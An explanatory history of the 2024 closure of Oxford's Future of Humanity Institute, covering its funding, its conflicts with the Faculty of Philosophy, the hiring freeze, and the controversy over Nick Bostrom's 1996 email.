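# The closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024

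## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and how did it depend on the Faculty of Philosophy?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. It closed on 16 April 2024, in its nineteenth year. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, according to FHI's closing statement.

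Most of what outsiders know about daily life at the institute comes from people who worked there. The fullest account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the Final Report that came out as FHI closed. Anders Sandberg was one of FHI's first researchers and stayed to the end, and he warns readers that his history "will not be unbiased, nor complete". The other long account, *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), is by a journalist. It relies mainly on interviews with former FHI staff, because Oxford answered detailed questions with the short statement it had already released. University documents and funders' records cover some of the funding and formal arrangements.

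### A three-year project

FHI's founder, Nick Bostrom, is a Swedish philosopher who also took degrees in physics and computational neuroscience. He was an active transhumanist, one of a loose group of people who want to use technology to radically extend human lifespans and abilities. From 2003 he held a postdoctoral fellowship in the Faculty of Philosophy. Around that time James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom heard of the plan through another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and took his case to the university's development office. FHI staff also tell a story of Bostrom winning Martin over at a donors' dinner, but Bostrom can no longer say which dinner happened when, and Martin died in 2013.

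Martin's 2005 gift of more than £70m was then the largest in Oxford's history. It founded the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, and a small part of it paid for FHI. Ough writes that this part was enough to fund a few people for three years.

Sandberg arrived in January 2006. He too was Swedish, with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, and he and Bostrom both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists. On its first web page, the Future of Humanity Institute had promised four research programmes: global catastrophic risks, maximising human potential, the ethics of human enhancement, and the impact of future technologies. In practice, the availability of grants influenced much of what it studied. FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008, in which the Oxford team worked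 on enhancing thinking and memory. Sandberg recalls that the researchers produced what the grant required and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about more.

One of those questions was existential risk. According to the University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it could prematurely wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently destroy most of that life's potential. Examples include an asteroid strike that killed everyone and a catastrophe from which survivors could never recover. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on dangers including asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology, and FHI held a conference on the same theme. There was hardly an academic field for this work.

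Two other ideas, effective altruism and longtermism, explain who later funded the institute. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and to do it. Toby Ord, an early FHI hire, helped start it by setting up Giving What We Can with Will MacAskill, then a graduate student. Members of the charity pledge a tenth of their income to charities they judge effective. The movement first focused on poverty in the developing world, but over the following decade much of it adopted longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists think reducing existential risk matters enormously, and FHI had been studying such risks since before effective altruism had a name.

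### Inside the faculty

FHI was part of the university, and its researchers were university employees. FHI's job adverts show that the institute directed their research while the Faculty of Philosophy administered their contracts. *Vacancy*, a notice from about 2008, describes the institute as "part of the James Martin 21st Century School" and names the Faculty of Philosophy as its host. *Senior Research Scholar*, an advert from about a decade later, names the faculty in its heading and as the department, and gives FHI as the location. The successful candidate would report to the director of an FHI programme.

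The faculty and the university had a say in FHI's hiring, pay, grants and outside jobs. Faculty members sat on the panels that chose FHI's staff, and Sandberg had to explain neuroscience to them at his own interview. He writes that early hires had to have work that such a panel could follow, and that senior appointments of people from disciplines outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". University pay scales applied to everyone. Bostrom told Ough of a Yale Law School graduate who began at FHI as an unpaid intern doing office chores and rose to a junior administrator's job that paid "next to nothing". Even after the funder and the university had both approved a grant, FHI could not spend the money until it reached an account within the faculty. Staff also needed permission to take outside jobs. When Allan Dafoe, who ran FHI's programme on the governance of AI, had the chance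 to take a senior role at the AI company DeepMind, the university ruled out a dual appointment, according to GovAI, the organisation that the programme became when it left Oxford in 2021.

For about its first ten years, FHI also had support from the Oxford Martin School, which was set up to work across faculties and encouraged the interdisciplinary and policy work that FHI wanted to do. The School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* says direct funding ended in 2012, while its *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) says it lasted until 2015. Sandberg's figures suggest how both could be roughly right, since the School's grants to FHI itself ran to 2012 and a second sum then came through a School programme on future technology. By the mid-2010s the School still collaborated with FHI but no longer funded it, and FHI had to settle its administrative affairs with the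 Faculty of Philosophy.

The faculty benefited from the arrangement because it could claim FHI's results as its own. In the early 2010s, when British universities had to show the government's research assessors that their work mattered outside academia, Oxford entered Bostrom's research on existential risk under philosophy. It listed his advice to government bodies and companies, his media appearances, and the £900,000 that the insurer Amlin had put into a joint project with FHI.

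FHI was an odd fit for the Faculty of Philosophy, and became more so over time. Ough writes that it came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers and grew larger than the faculty. The second claim is hard to judge because he gives no headcount for FHI or the faculty.

### How the institute worked

Bostrom wanted to find unusually able people and shield them from distractions. FHI staff had no teaching duties, and the pressure to publish in conventional journals eased over time. Sandberg says FHI had very few planning meetings and little hierarchy; people met to argue about ideas, often in front of the whiteboards that lined the main room. He lists tolerance for eccentrics among the things that shaped FHI.

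The drawback was job insecurity, as contracts ran for two or three years. Sandberg explains that dismissing anyone at Oxford is difficult, so a short contract let FHI take a chance on someone unproven and part ways later. He estimates that "maybe about 30%" of hires were offered an extension. He thinks the short contracts also filtered out careerists. They could just as well have filtered out people with families or mortgages, which he does not discuss.

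Some of FHI's supporters criticized its informality. Before making its first large grant, the funder Open Philanthropy looked closely at the institute and worried that junior researchers got little attention from senior staff (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Much of FHI's most important work seemed to come from Bostrom, who gave junior researchers limited guidance, so extra money might buy less than it appeared to. Sandberg partly agrees, writing that a loose structure that suited a handful of people could not survive growth, and that FHI "somewhat failed" to replace it gracefully.

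Short contracts also meant that FHI had to keep hiring just to stay the same size, regardless of anyone's management style. As a crude estimate, if only 30% of staff stay on after a contract of two or three years, an institute of 40 people needs nine to fourteen new ones every year. Each appointment had to go through the faculty.

### *Superintelligence* and the money that followed

FHI started with three salaried researchers besides the director. Much of its growth came after one book was published, and just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, along with interns, summer fellows and visitors.

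In 2009 Bostrom began writing a book about existential risks in general. The chapter on artificial intelligence outgrew the rest, and in 2014 he published it as a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which warned that creating machines far more capable than people could be humanity's last act, for good or ill. FHI had begun to turn towards AI before the book came out. It held its first conference on the subject in January 2011 and hired two technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it in public. Musk became a donor, and in October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

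Sandberg dates a substantial rise in funding from the success of *Superintelligence*, and the funder's reasoning supports this. Nick Beckstead, who assessed the 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy, called the book FHI's most significant output so far and hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. Beckstead had himself co-written an FHI report in 2014.

For the years up to 2016, the Final Report itemises the following income:

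| Source of funds | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| Private donor, supplement to that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, joint project on systemic risk | 2013–2016 | £900,000 |
| Other private donors | before 2016 | £760,000 |
| **Total** | | **£4.385m** |

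The Martin School's share works out at 57%, Amlin's at 21% and the private donors' at 22%, close to the 60, 20 and 20 per cent that Sandberg gives. But the total understates FHI's whole income because it leaves out the EU money for ENHANCE, a €2m grant from the European Research Council for work on decisions under uncertainty, and $1.8m that FHI researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Sandberg mentions all three elsewhere in the same report. The last two alone would add roughly £2.5m to £3m at the exchange rates of the time, although FHI probably spent part of that after 2016. Sandberg's percentages add up to 100 without any academic grants, yet by March 2017, according to the funder, such grants supplied most of FHI's yearly income of about £1m.

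Open Philanthropy changed the scale of FHI's funding. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, belongs to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has close ties to effective altruism. Most of its £1.6m grant in 2017 went into FHI's reserves, which rose from about £327,000 to £1.327m, so that FHI could promise people jobs before the next academic grant came through.

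The 2018 award was much larger, and at £13.3m was the largest donation in the faculty's history at that time. The University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* gives the amount as "up to" £13.3m, with £6m committed at once and the rest contingent on hiring. *Future of Humanity Institute*, the record published by the funder, Open Philanthropy, lists $12.25m, or between £9m and £10m, as committed by January 2021. Sandberg calls the foundation's support "generous and unrestricted", which fits the 2017 grant better than the 2018 award, whose largest parts were for a training programme, biosecurity, and the governance of AI.

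The hiring condition made FHI more dependent on the faculty, because FHI had to recruit to draw the rest of the money and could recruit only through the faculty. According to Sandberg, a large part of the award went unspent.

Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI in all, totalling about $20.4m. They include $3.1m in 2021 for early-career researchers and $400,000 for administration and operations. The $400,000 went through a charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK.

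Between 2017 and 2019 FHI used its new money to set up teams with wide autonomy. The AI governance programme became the largest. The Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018 under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, gave young researchers two years to establish themselves, and a scholarship scheme funded doctoral students in fields from law to zoology. FHI was still based in Littlegate House, the office block in central Oxford where it had started out alongside the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. By October 2019 there were desks in every corner of the building.

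In 2021, during the pandemic, FHI moved from Littlegate House to Trajan House, a converted school building further out. Its neighbours there included the Centre for Effective Altruism, several like-minded non-profits and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), another institute in the same faculty with ties to effective altruism. FHI's position between the university and the non-profits showed in small ways. For instance, the non-profits' staff could use the building's nap room, but FHI's staff, as university employees, could not. FHI also needed less space than before. The faculty had stopped its hiring in 2020, with occasional exceptions, and by June 2022 its headcount was back to its 2017 level.

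## Why did the faculty freeze the institute's hiring and fundraising?

Oxford appears never to have explained publicly why FHI had to stop hiring and raising money. In its short closure statement, which Ough reprints, the university said it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" but did not mention the freeze. Any account of the reasons therefore relies on witnesses, nearly all from FHI, who disagree about how much the faculty and FHI were each to blame.

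It is unclear who made the decision. FHI's closing statement and Sandberg both name the Faculty of Philosophy, while Ough writes that the university imposed the freeze. They could be describing the same decision, since both the faculty and the university were involved in FHI's appointments. Neither Sandberg nor Ough quotes a letter or minute that would settle the point.

### What the freeze did

By Ough's account, the freeze began in late 2020 and came as a shock to FHI. The institute could not hire staff, take on new research scholars or raise money, though it occasionally negotiated an exception. One researcher, who received a job offer in late 2020, started in October 2021 and later recalled being among the last to join. According to the same researcher, the Research Scholars Programme tried to recruit a new cohort in January 2021 but could not. Open Philanthropy made its grant for early-career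 researchers that year, so the fundraising freeze was not total, but nearly two years later the programme still had no new scholars.

FHI was not short of money. Sandberg attributes the unspent part of the 2018 award first to the faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and then to the freeze. Nobody seems to have published the unspent sum. A commenter on an internet forum cited the Final Report for a figure of £10m or more "sitting in the bank" in 2020, but the report contains no such figure, and the commenter had inferred it from the size of the grants. Some of the unspent money may never have reached Oxford, because part of the award depended on hiring.

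The hiring freeze did more damage than the fundraising freeze because FHI's contracts were so short. At Sandberg's rate of extensions, a staff of 40 would shrink to about a dozen within three years even if nobody resigned, and many people did. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs, left in June 2022, and the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. The researcher who had joined in 2021 lost a line manager that summer and never got another.

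Sandberg blames the freeze for the loss of FHI's lead researchers and most promising juniors. That is probably right for people whose contracts ran out, but not for everyone. The researcher who joined in 2021 went part-time within months to work for an organisation with a clearer strategy and more concrete projects. He or she later left FHI altogether, partly because it had so little management.

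The freeze seems to have been aimed at FHI in particular. Many universities cut back on recruitment during the pandemic, but that does not explain the freeze well. GPI, FHI's neighbour in the same faculty, kept hiring after FHI had to stop, according to the same researcher. FHI also relied heavily on donations, so leaving its posts empty would have saved the university little money.

### The case against the faculty

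In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine article that preceded his book, Ough reports that every former employee he spoke to thought the faculty was trying to strangle the institute with the freeze and the measures that came with it. Bostrom told him that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when the faculty was bringing in new rules and procedures "to throw sand into the gears". After the closure, Bostrom also complained of a "pressure to conform", according to *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell.

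In 2019, FHI staff held a brainstorming session on existential risks to FHI itself, typing ideas into a shared document and voting on them. An FHI veteran told Ough that many of the suggestions were some version of "administrative headwinds", and that a hiring freeze was among them. This is one person's memory of an unpublished document, and FHI's closing statement, which also uses the phrase "administrative headwinds", may have influenced it. If the recollection is accurate, the freeze was less unexpected than Ough's account suggests, and relations were already poor before the pandemic.

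The best-known evidence is Sandberg's report that it took 308 emails, read and written, to get one small grant into FHI's account within the faculty. Staff began to use "the Oxford" as a joke unit for that amount of work. Carrick Flynn, the administrator who handled the emails, has since confirmed the number.

Three hundred emails about money that everyone had already approved show that the system was slow, but not that anyone was hostile. Neither Flynn nor Sandberg has broken the total down, so some of the emails could have been the faculty chasing FHI for paperwork. They also don't date the grant, and the episode may well have happened years before the freeze, since Flynn was at FHI when it launched its AI governance programme in 2017.

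A more serious case arose in the first months of the pandemic, when Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, advised officials in several governments and had 10,000 users a day. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have given warning of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money. The university would have found it too difficult to accept, in part because the grant would have paid for software engineers from outside Oxford, and the expansion never happened.

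Kulveit did not allege malice. He told Ough that the crisis moved faster than universities process grants, and that he came to fear the same would be true of other risks FHI studied. His account weakens the case for doing urgent work at a university, but it would apply to most universities, not just Oxford.

FHI also lost its largest team when the AI governance programme (GovAI) left in 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape restrictions imposed by the faculty's administration. The only restriction on record from GovAI's side is the refusal of Allan Dafoe's dual appointment with DeepMind, and a university could have ordinary reasons for that, such as a conflict of interest. Still, GovAI's success as an independent organisation suggests that the restrictions had been holding it back.

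Several unnamed staff told Ough that relations got worse when a new faculty chair, Chris Timpson, arrived in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. The timing is weak evidence against him because the £13.3m award came the same year, and a faculty office that suddenly had to recruit for a fast-growing institute would have come under strain whoever was in charge. Sandberg's explanation of the unspent money starts with the faculty's limited capacity, which is more believable than hostility for the period before 2020.

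### The case against FHI's management

The main testimony against FHI's management comes from one of its former managers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. He joined as an administrator in 2011, stayed for about four years and later became the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, FHI's counterpart in Cambridge. Sandberg praises him in the Final Report as "very capable", which makes him hard to dismiss as an enemy of the institute. After the closure, Ó hÉigeartaigh objected that people were telling a one-sided story and wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", mostly over administrative matters that had little to do with its intellectual independence.

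Ó hÉigeartaigh's best example concerns the faculty's head of administration, whom FHI's staff regarded as a petty tyrant when he arrived. Ó hÉigeartaigh went to meet the man and arranged monthly meetings, where he explained what FHI wanted to do and the two of them worked out how to do it. Nearly everything was possible, though sometimes FHI had to follow a process it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. FHI's shortcuts had been creating a lot of extra work for the administrator. Once they stopped, he regularly worked overtime to help the institute meet deadlines, and one Easter Monday he helped solve a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

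If that is accurate, at least some of what FHI's staff took for obstruction was a reaction to their own behaviour, and about an hour a month was enough to fix it. Ó hÉigeartaigh blames Bostrom for much of the trouble, calling him stubborn about things that hardly mattered, even fonts and cups. He expected Bostrom's handling of the relationship to be the biggest cause of FHI's end.

One objection to relying on Ó hÉigeartaigh's account is that he left around 2015, five years before the freeze. He partly concedes this, writing that by the later years the friction was probably too entrenched for friendly meetings to work. He also thinks Oxford behaved very badly at times, though not much worse than one should expect from a huge and ancient institution. But he stayed involved after he moved to Cambridge, and says he was working with Oxford to find a solution as late as 2022. His testimony is strong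 evidence of how the relationship went wrong, but weaker evidence of why the faculty acted when it did.

Flynn, who spent three and a half years at FHI, divides the blame differently. He says "Oxford killed it" after a years-long struggle in which FHI's operations staff sacrificed their health and family lives to keep it going. But he credits Ó hÉigeartaigh with helping to keep FHI alive by carefully managing relations with the faculty, and urges people to take Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously, even where it conflicts with Flynn's own experience. Flynn compares that work to being caught between one belt grinder and another, bigger one. Although Flynn sides with FHI, his comparison suggests that the pressure came from FHI as well as the faculty.

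Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021 and explained why in a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some of FHI's allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes its tone as gentle. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute. A colleague recalled seeing a resignation letter circulated that month, almost certainly the same one, in which a senior member of staff blamed FHI's inability to hire or raise funds on an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty".

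Somebody other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter on, and it reached the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", the product of effective altruism's habit of extreme openness, and that it "set us back administratively by about a year". Ough does not report him disputing its contents. The letter cannot have caused the freeze, which was already months old. But it could have prolonged the freeze, as Bostrom believes, by giving the faculty a senior insider's confirmation of its complaints.

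Other people describe Bostrom in similar terms. The researcher who joined in 2021 had an office about twenty feet from his but, in more than a year, dealt with him only in one group call and one or two email threads. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic of FHI, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness might suit a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a politically delicate position. Even Sandberg accepts that FHI neglected university politics.

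The faculty's known grievances about day-to-day conduct are small. It criticised FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and Ough was told that the faculty ended up paying the monthly charges. One such incident would not justify freezing an institute, but dozens over fifteen years might make an administrator much less willing to do it favours. FHI needed those favours because its way of working depended on exceptions.

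FHI also went over the faculty's head by asking Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. He does not date the appeal, so it may have helped to provoke the freeze, or it may have come afterwards as a desperate last resort. Either way, the faculty would have had little reason to welcome a donor asking the head of the university to loosen the faculty's control over its own staff.

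### Different aims under one roof

Much of the dispute can be explained without blaming anyone. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom thought they differed similarly on hiring. The faculty, he said, would appoint someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired forty years later, appoint someone else to teach it. FHI wanted to work on whatever question seemed most important that year, with whoever could help. A former staff member recalled losing a recruit because the faculty moved too slowly.

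FHI and the faculty had been closer at the start. FHI had little money then, and Sandberg says its researchers felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. They produced 40 journal articles between November 2005 and July 2007. Once *Superintelligence* had attracted large donors, FHI no longer had to work that way, and it hired more people from outside philosophy to write policy reports and do technical research on AI. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers apparently "didn't have much regard for it". A former member of FHI suspected jealousy, but it would also be natural for philosophers to doubt work they were not trained to judge.

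FHI's growth seems a better explanation for why the faculty acted in 2020 than a difference in outlook alone, because the institute had been an unusual part of the faculty since 2005. The faculty also recognised work other than journal articles, since Oxford had claimed credit for FHI's influence on governments and companies in research assessments. When FHI had only a handful of researchers, Bostrom could run it with little attention to procedure, and the faculty could tolerate that. With 40 staff on short contracts, the same habits would have meant a constant stream of appointments, visas, grants and exceptions for a faculty office set up for different work.

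### Why GPI could hire when FHI could not

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is a useful check on these explanations because it had so much in common with FHI. The two shared a faculty, a building and some funders, and GPI employed Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. GPI says it opened in 2018, the year in which FHI's staff say their relations with the faculty worsened. Open Philanthropy supported GPI in February 2023, during FHI's freeze, and later recommended two more grants worth almost £2.4m, to go through the university and the charity Effective Ventures.

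This makes it hard to believe that the faculty froze FHI out of simple dislike for effective altruism. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university had "a weird beef" with the movement, but a faculty with such a grudge would hardly have let GPI keep recruiting. One outsider suggested that GPI got around the faculty by having a friendly foundation employ its people. The researcher who joined FHI in 2021 disagreed and thought the university employed most or all of GPI's staff.

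The two institutes studied similar subjects, so subject matter does not explain the difference either. Both wrote about extinction, the far future and the moral status of AI. In *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called GPI the closest thing to FHI at Oxford and thought that many of its papers could as easily have come from FHI. But GPI published much of this work in respected philosophy journals, such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and ran academic workshops and memorial lectures. Ough calls it "less zany" than FHI and "more academically legible".

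The comparison with GPI is limited because GPI also closed, at the end of July 2025, about fifteen months after FHI. The history on its website gives no reason. GPI may not have found a lasting way to do this kind of research at Oxford, or it may have closed for some other reason. Still, during the freeze the faculty could process appointments for an institute with ties to effective altruism. This suggests the cause was something particular to FHI, possibly its size, its manners, its director or a personal quarrel with him.

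The most likely explanation is that the faculty had more FHI-related work than it could handle, no longer trusted FHI to follow the rules, and used its power over appointments. That would explain the timing better than a clash of cultures, and GPI's exemption better than a campaign against effective altruism. This is an inference, and the faculty might give a quite different account.

It may already have done so in private. The faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022, according to the researcher who had joined the previous autumn and who never heard the outcome. Another person, whom the university consulted about FHI's position and the options for its future, has said that relations were "highly dysfunctional" by then. Bostrom's 1996 email did not become public until January 2023.

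## Did Bostrom's 1996 email bring about the closure?

Bostrom's email about race and intelligence probably did not bring about the closure by itself. It became public in January 2023, more than two years after the freeze began and about a year after the faculty's formal review of FHI. Bostrom says the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure. But the affair took FHI's director away for much of 2023, when the institute badly needed allies in Oxford, and probably made those allies harder to find.

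### The collapse of FTX

FHI's reputation had already suffered from its links to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent backer of effective altruism. In the summer of 2022 he and his allies were in the Bahamas, planning to give large sums to longtermist causes. People from Trajan House, including FHI staff, flew back and forth to join them, though Toby Ord was apparently reluctant to get involved. FTX collapsed that November (Ough says October), and Bankman-Fried turned out to have defrauded its customers on a huge scale.

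Ough writes that Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged the reputation of FHI along with the rest of the movement. He imagines the philosophers' displeasure but reports no reaction from the faculty. The loss of a possible donor probably made little immediate difference, since the freeze limited FHI's fundraising anyway. Will MacAskill was a friend of Bankman-Fried, according to Cherwell, yet MacAskill's institute, GPI, outlived FHI, so a link to Bankman-Fried wasn't enough to close an institute.

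### What Bostrom wrote in 1996 and 2023

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, told the Extropians, who were discussing offensive ways of communicating, that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" style. His example, according to the extract in The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email*, was the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites", which he said he liked and thought was true. He denied disliking black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. He explained that he meant black people's average IQ was probably lower than that of humanity in general, though he might be wrong about the facts. He thought most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, which he spelled out with a racial slur.

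The slur was therefore part of Bostrom's description of how other people would understand him. The claim about intelligence was his own.

Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become a critic of the movement, found the message about 26 years later. Bostrom heard that Torres was likely to publish it, so he published it first, in a document dated 9 January 2023. Bostrom does not use Twitter, so Sandberg posted the document there for him.

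Bostrom began *Apology for an Old Email* by saying he was writing because somebody was digging through the mailing list's archives for embarrassing material and he feared "smear campaigns". He then reproduced the message and wrote, "I completely repudiate this disgusting email". He called the slur repulsive, said the email did not accurately represent his views "then or now", and added that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it.

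He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare led to unequal outcomes, sometimes including "disparities in skills and cognitive capacity". He listed charities he had supported, including the Black Health Alliance and the Iodine Global Network. He took no position on whether genes, alongside environmental factors, contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. He said this was not his area of expertise and he would leave the debate to people who knew more.

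Bostrom rejected the email as a whole but never said whether he still believed its claim about average IQ. It is also hard to see how the email could have misrepresented his views in 1996, since he wrote in it that he thought the sentence was true. Perhaps he meant that the wording conveyed a contempt he did not feel, but he didn't explain.

Bostrom also wrote in the apology that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", and referred to the atrocities committed in its name. But he added that bioethicists sometimes use the word much more broadly, for instance to cover genetic screening for prospective parents undergoing IVF. In that broader sense, he supported some uses and opposed others. He generally favoured wide parental choice, including some uses that would count as enhancement rather than treatment. These views were not new, since he had published on the ethics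 of enhancement for years. But they were awkward to defend in an apology for a racist email, and Torres and other critics cited both the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism.

### Condemnation and defence

Oxford responded quickly, telling The Daily Beast that it and the Faculty of Philosophy were investigating and that it condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed in the email.

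The Centre for Effective Altruism, FHI's neighbour in Trajan House, also condemned him. On 12 January it posted a one-paragraph statement, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*, on the effective altruism movement's online forum (Hashim, 2023). The statement began with the principle that "all people count equally" and called his words "recklessly flawed and reprehensible". One commenter objected in a popular reply that this principle was not a core belief of effective altruism and that the statement was too vague about what it was condemning. Another accused the centre of "publicly knifing" a founding figure of the movement. Others answered that leaders should expect more scrutiny, not less. The centre later said that the text had started as a quote for journalists and that posting it on the forum was a mistake. It did not withdraw the condemnation, but said it had not meant to imply that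 Bostrom rejected equality.

Many critics thought the apology evasive. The Daily Beast noted that Bostrom did not explicitly apologise for what he had said about IQ. *End of the Future of Humanity*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group critical of human genetic modification, was harsher, arguing that he had "tried to slide away" and apparently still believed the claim. That goes beyond the evidence, because he had neither repeated the claim nor withdrawn it. The student newspaper The Oxford Blue reported him as claiming that there might be a disparity in cognitive capacity between white and black people. Bostrom's sentence about disparities did not mention race, but readers could easily take it that way in an apology for that particular email.

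A member of the effective altruism movement argued in more detail on the forum that the apology was defensive because it dwelt on the email's age, on what other people had posted to the list, and on the risk of smears. Her larger complaint was that Bostrom had discussed race and intelligence without acknowledging what such ideas had led to, including about 60,000 sterilisations under American eugenics programmes. She also thought that differences in environment explained gaps in attainment much better.

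Bostrom had defenders too. Sandberg argued that "levels of offensiveness change as cultural attitudes change", according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Others praised Bostrom's candour, including a black Nigerian forum user living in Britain, who wrote that the episode had slightly improved their opinion of him because he had not pretended to hold more acceptable views. Another black commenter replied that most black people they had spoken to were deeply hurt, and that nobody would praise a Holocaust denier for being sincere.

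The defence of Bostrom's candour is only partly convincing. As another forum user argued, he could have written a much better apology without misstating his beliefs. For example, he didn't have to begin with his fear of being smeared. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology, and one former member told Ough it was "insensitive". On 4 March a forum post that linked to the Centre for Effective Altruism's statement called for Bostrom to step down as FHI's director.

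### Suspension

The university suspended Bostrom during the investigation. It barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing anything connected with FHI, and a former colleague described him as "an extreme stickler for rules". FHI's staff wanted to know where the institute stood. By their account, the university refused to discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director, even though Bostrom was the director and was not allowed to deal with it.

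The investigation ended in Bostrom's favour on 10 August 2023, seven months after the apology. Ough does not say when the suspension began, so it may have lasted somewhat less than seven months. The university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist or believe that he held racist views, and that it considered his apology sincere. It also welcomed his "deep and meaningful reflection" since then.

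Only three sentences of the finding are public, with an ellipsis after the first. Bostrom added them to the end of the apology on his website. They don't show whether the investigators criticised his conduct or attached any conditions to his return. He did go back to his official duties, which suggests that the investigators found nothing they considered serious enough to remove him.

### The failed rescue plans

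Senior staff spent FHI's last years looking for solutions to its problems. They considered keeping Bostrom as head of research and handing management to a chief executive, which would have addressed the main complaint in Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university, but staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. FHI also held talks about moving to the Faculty of Physics. Some staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged that plan, but Ough gives no evidence for this.

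The email could have done the most damage by making it harder for FHI to find a new home in Oxford. A college or another faculty would have had to take on an institute whose director was under investigation over a racist message and could not speak to his staff. Anyone in the university who wanted to help would have had an obvious reason to wait. The person the university had consulted before the scandal about FHI's options said the email could hardly have helped FHI win allies in Oxford, but stressed that relations had already broken down.

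Still, this is an inference. Ough does not date the individual plans, so some may have failed before January 2023. Nobody from a college or the Faculty of Physics has said publicly that the email put them off. The chief executive plan and a move out of Oxford also faced obstacles unrelated to the email, including the faculty's distrust and the staff's wish to stay.

### How the institute closed

According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, within about five months of the finding that cleared Bostrom. The freeze had been weakening FHI all along, although the timing looks suspicious at first because FHI survived three years of the freeze but closed less than sixteen months after the email came out. By late 2022 its seminars were dwindling, and Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had been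 there since 2019, recalled that the institute already seemed to be "dying a slow death".

Some staff seem to have learned of the closure casually. In March 2024 a university IT worker interrupted Hammond at his desk in Trajan House, told him that FHI was closing and asked for his computer back. Hammond said he wasn't surprised to hear it from the IT department. The staff left, and the university forbade the building's other occupants to use the empty room. Bostrom, who was working in an Alpine chalet, said the news was a relief because he had expected the faculty to let FHI "bleed out".

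FHI closed on 16 April. Ord gathered the remaining staff and some friends for what they now call the institute's wake. In his eulogy, he described the closure as "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. If he was right, FHI would have closed even without the email.

### The reasons given

Oxford issued at least two statements about the closure. In its statement to the Oxford Times, it presented the decision as the result of a regular review of research structures. In its statement to Cherwell, it called the decision "difficult" and thanked the research team, but did not mention a review. Both statements acknowledged FHI's contribution to its field, but neither explained what was wrong with the institute or referred to the email.

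Bostrom says he was given a more specific reason, that the university lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He says he asked whether the email had played any part and was told it had not. Ough reports that Oxford has not contradicted this, but its silence is weak confirmation because it did not answer Ough's other questions either. Oxford would also have had good reason not to cite the email when it closed FHI, since it had just cleared Bostrom of racism in the same affair.

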